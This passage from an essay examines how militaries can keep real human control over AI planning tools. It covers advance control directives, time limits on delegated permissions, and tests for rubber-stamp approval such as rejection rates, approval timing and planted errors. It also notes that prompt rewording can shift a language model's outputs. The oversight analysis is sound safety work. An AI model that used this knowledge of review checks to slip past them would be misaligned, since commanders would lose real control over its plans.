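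The source of time pressure also matters, because the need to act before an enemy does is a good reason for speed but doesn't justify a quota. Amoroso and colleagues distinguish time pressure that is inherent in the situation, as with nuclear missiles, from pressure that superiors create by demanding that people keep up with a machine. Their example of the second is Israeli targeting in Gaza, where an unnamed source told +972 Magazine that automation had raised the production of targets from 50 a year to 100 a day.

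*Decision-Based Artificial Intelligence and the Strategic Reordering of Military Power* (Annett, 2026) proposes switching between forms of human control as a war changes. People would stay in the loop for decisions that commit a force, and on the loop when machines need to take the initiative. Annett adds a role "near the loop", in which people continuously influence how the system frames problems and what thresholds it uses. This is more sensible than a single rule for every situation. But a decision can be both urgent and likely to escalate a war, so it needs more human involvement even though there is less time for it. If the system moves people out of the loop whenever events speed up, they will lose the power to approve decisions when they may need it most. A commander should therefore decide when to switch.

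### Limits set in advance

An opinion article in Breaking Defense (2026) argues that pausing an automated process for human approval slows the AI and leaves the person only a few options. It recommends building the commander's intent into the algorithm beforehand, so that human choices set the bounds for every automated decision. This compromise is meant to keep the speed of automation while leaving the important choices to a person.

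Devitt, a philosopher and cognitive scientist, proposes that a commander sign an "advance control directive" for a period when nobody can intervene in an autonomous system. The idea comes from medicine, where patients can write an advance care directive about the treatment they want if they become unable to decide. Before signing, the commander would work through scenarios in simulation with lawyers, engineers and other experts, slowing down fast systems and speeding up slow ones until people could follow what the systems did. The directive would state the permitted missions and conditions, the commander's goals and attitude to risk, who is responsible for what, and which records the system must keep. Devitt's less controversial examples include robots that search tunnels for trapped miners and torpedoes sent to disable a ship.

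This is a big improvement on the "blank check" responsibility that Champagne and Tonkens proposed, because the commander studies particular actions before accepting responsibility for them. It also moves the careful thinking to a time when people can do it. Devitt adds that the signature means little if the commander had only partial information, just as a patient's consent may be invalid if the doctors left out something important.

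Her medical comparison also provides the best argument against the proposal. She reports extensive evidence that advance care directives make no difference to important outcomes, because patients' conditions change quickly and discussing every situation that might arise is very hard. She warns armies to take this seriously, but replies that a machine, unlike a person, can't change its mind or depart from the actions it is allowed to take. That may be true of a simple torpedo, but it is a poor description of a language model, whose output can change substantially when somebody rewords the input. Limits on an AI planner therefore need to be in separate software that blocks forbidden orders, not just in the model's instructions.

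Limits can also be badly chosen. The Patriot battery that shot down a British jet in 2003 used preset criteria that were too broad. In Gaza, the preset allowance of civilian deaths that Israeli officers described made strikes easier to approve. A commander shouldn't set such an allowance for the market, because whether the harm is excessive depends on who is there and what the attack would gain at the time.

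Routes for the food trucks are better suited to advance permission. Before going to sleep, the commander could let the AI planner move trucks between three roads that engineers have cleared, as long as no truck passes within 300 metres of the fighting. The permission also needs a time limit. Devitt writes of a "specified temporal period" but gives no explicit rule for when a directive expires. The ICRC's 2021 position on autonomous weapons, which Amoroso and colleagues use as a model, calls for limits on duration, scope and scale. For the trucks, those limits could be six hours, three roads and ten route changes.

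The permission should lapse early if the bridge falls, the armed group accepts a truce, the division changes the mission, a new commander takes over or the vendor updates the model. In Devitt's scheme, the system compares what its sensors detect with the information in the directive, which could help it recognise some of these changes. But it can't be relied on to detect a market day if nobody has given it the dates. A short time limit is useful because it makes a person look again even when the software has detected nothing new.

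When the permission lapses, the planner should stop issuing changes. Stopping the trucks could be dangerous if they are on an exposed road, so the commander has to decide beforehand where they should go.

### Signs that control is only nominal

If a headquarters almost never rejects a recommendation, its reviewers may not be checking the plans properly, or the planner may be very good. Suppose 3% of its plans are unviable, as judges found for the best tool in the Air Force's DASH-3 experiment. A reviewer who caught every bad plan would have a 54% chance of finding none in a batch of 20, but only about a 5% chance of finding none in 100 (0.97 to the power of 100). It would therefore be suspicious if reviewers rejected none of 100 plans, though 20 plans without a rejection would prove little. This test works only if the army has a fair idea of the error rate, which may be quite different in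 a real war.

Approvals that take seconds are easier to interpret than long reviews. At 240 words a minute, a fairly normal reading speed, a thousand-word plan takes just over four minutes to read. If the log shows that the commander approved the plan 20 seconds after opening it, the commander didn't read it then. But the staff may already have spent an hour talking through the plan at the map, so investigators need to ask. A long review doesn't prove much either, since someone can leave a document open without reading it.

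A good way to check whether the commander made the decision is to ask them to explain the plan without looking at the screen. They should be able to say in ordinary words why the chosen plan is better than the detour, whom it puts at risk, and what news would make them stop it. An officer who can only say that the system rated the plan highest has approved it without deciding much. Battalion commanders should get similar questions, because they will have to act on the commander's intent when the plan no longer fits.

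Some signs that humans are losing command of planning appear before anyone has approved a bad plan. A source who spoke to +972 about targeting in Gaza compared the work to a factory and said superiors judged the staff by how many targets they produced. Officers judged this way have a reason to approve quickly, whatever their training. It is also a bad sign if nobody can remember the last time an officer stopped a recommendation, or if the officer who did so had to spend a week justifying it.

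Armies could also check for nominal control in exercises by planting errors in drafts and seeing whether reviewers catch them. Nobody appears to have published such a test. Mysyshyn told the hearing that tests should include realistic time pressure. The results would then show how much time reviewers need, so the army wouldn't have to assume five minutes a draft.
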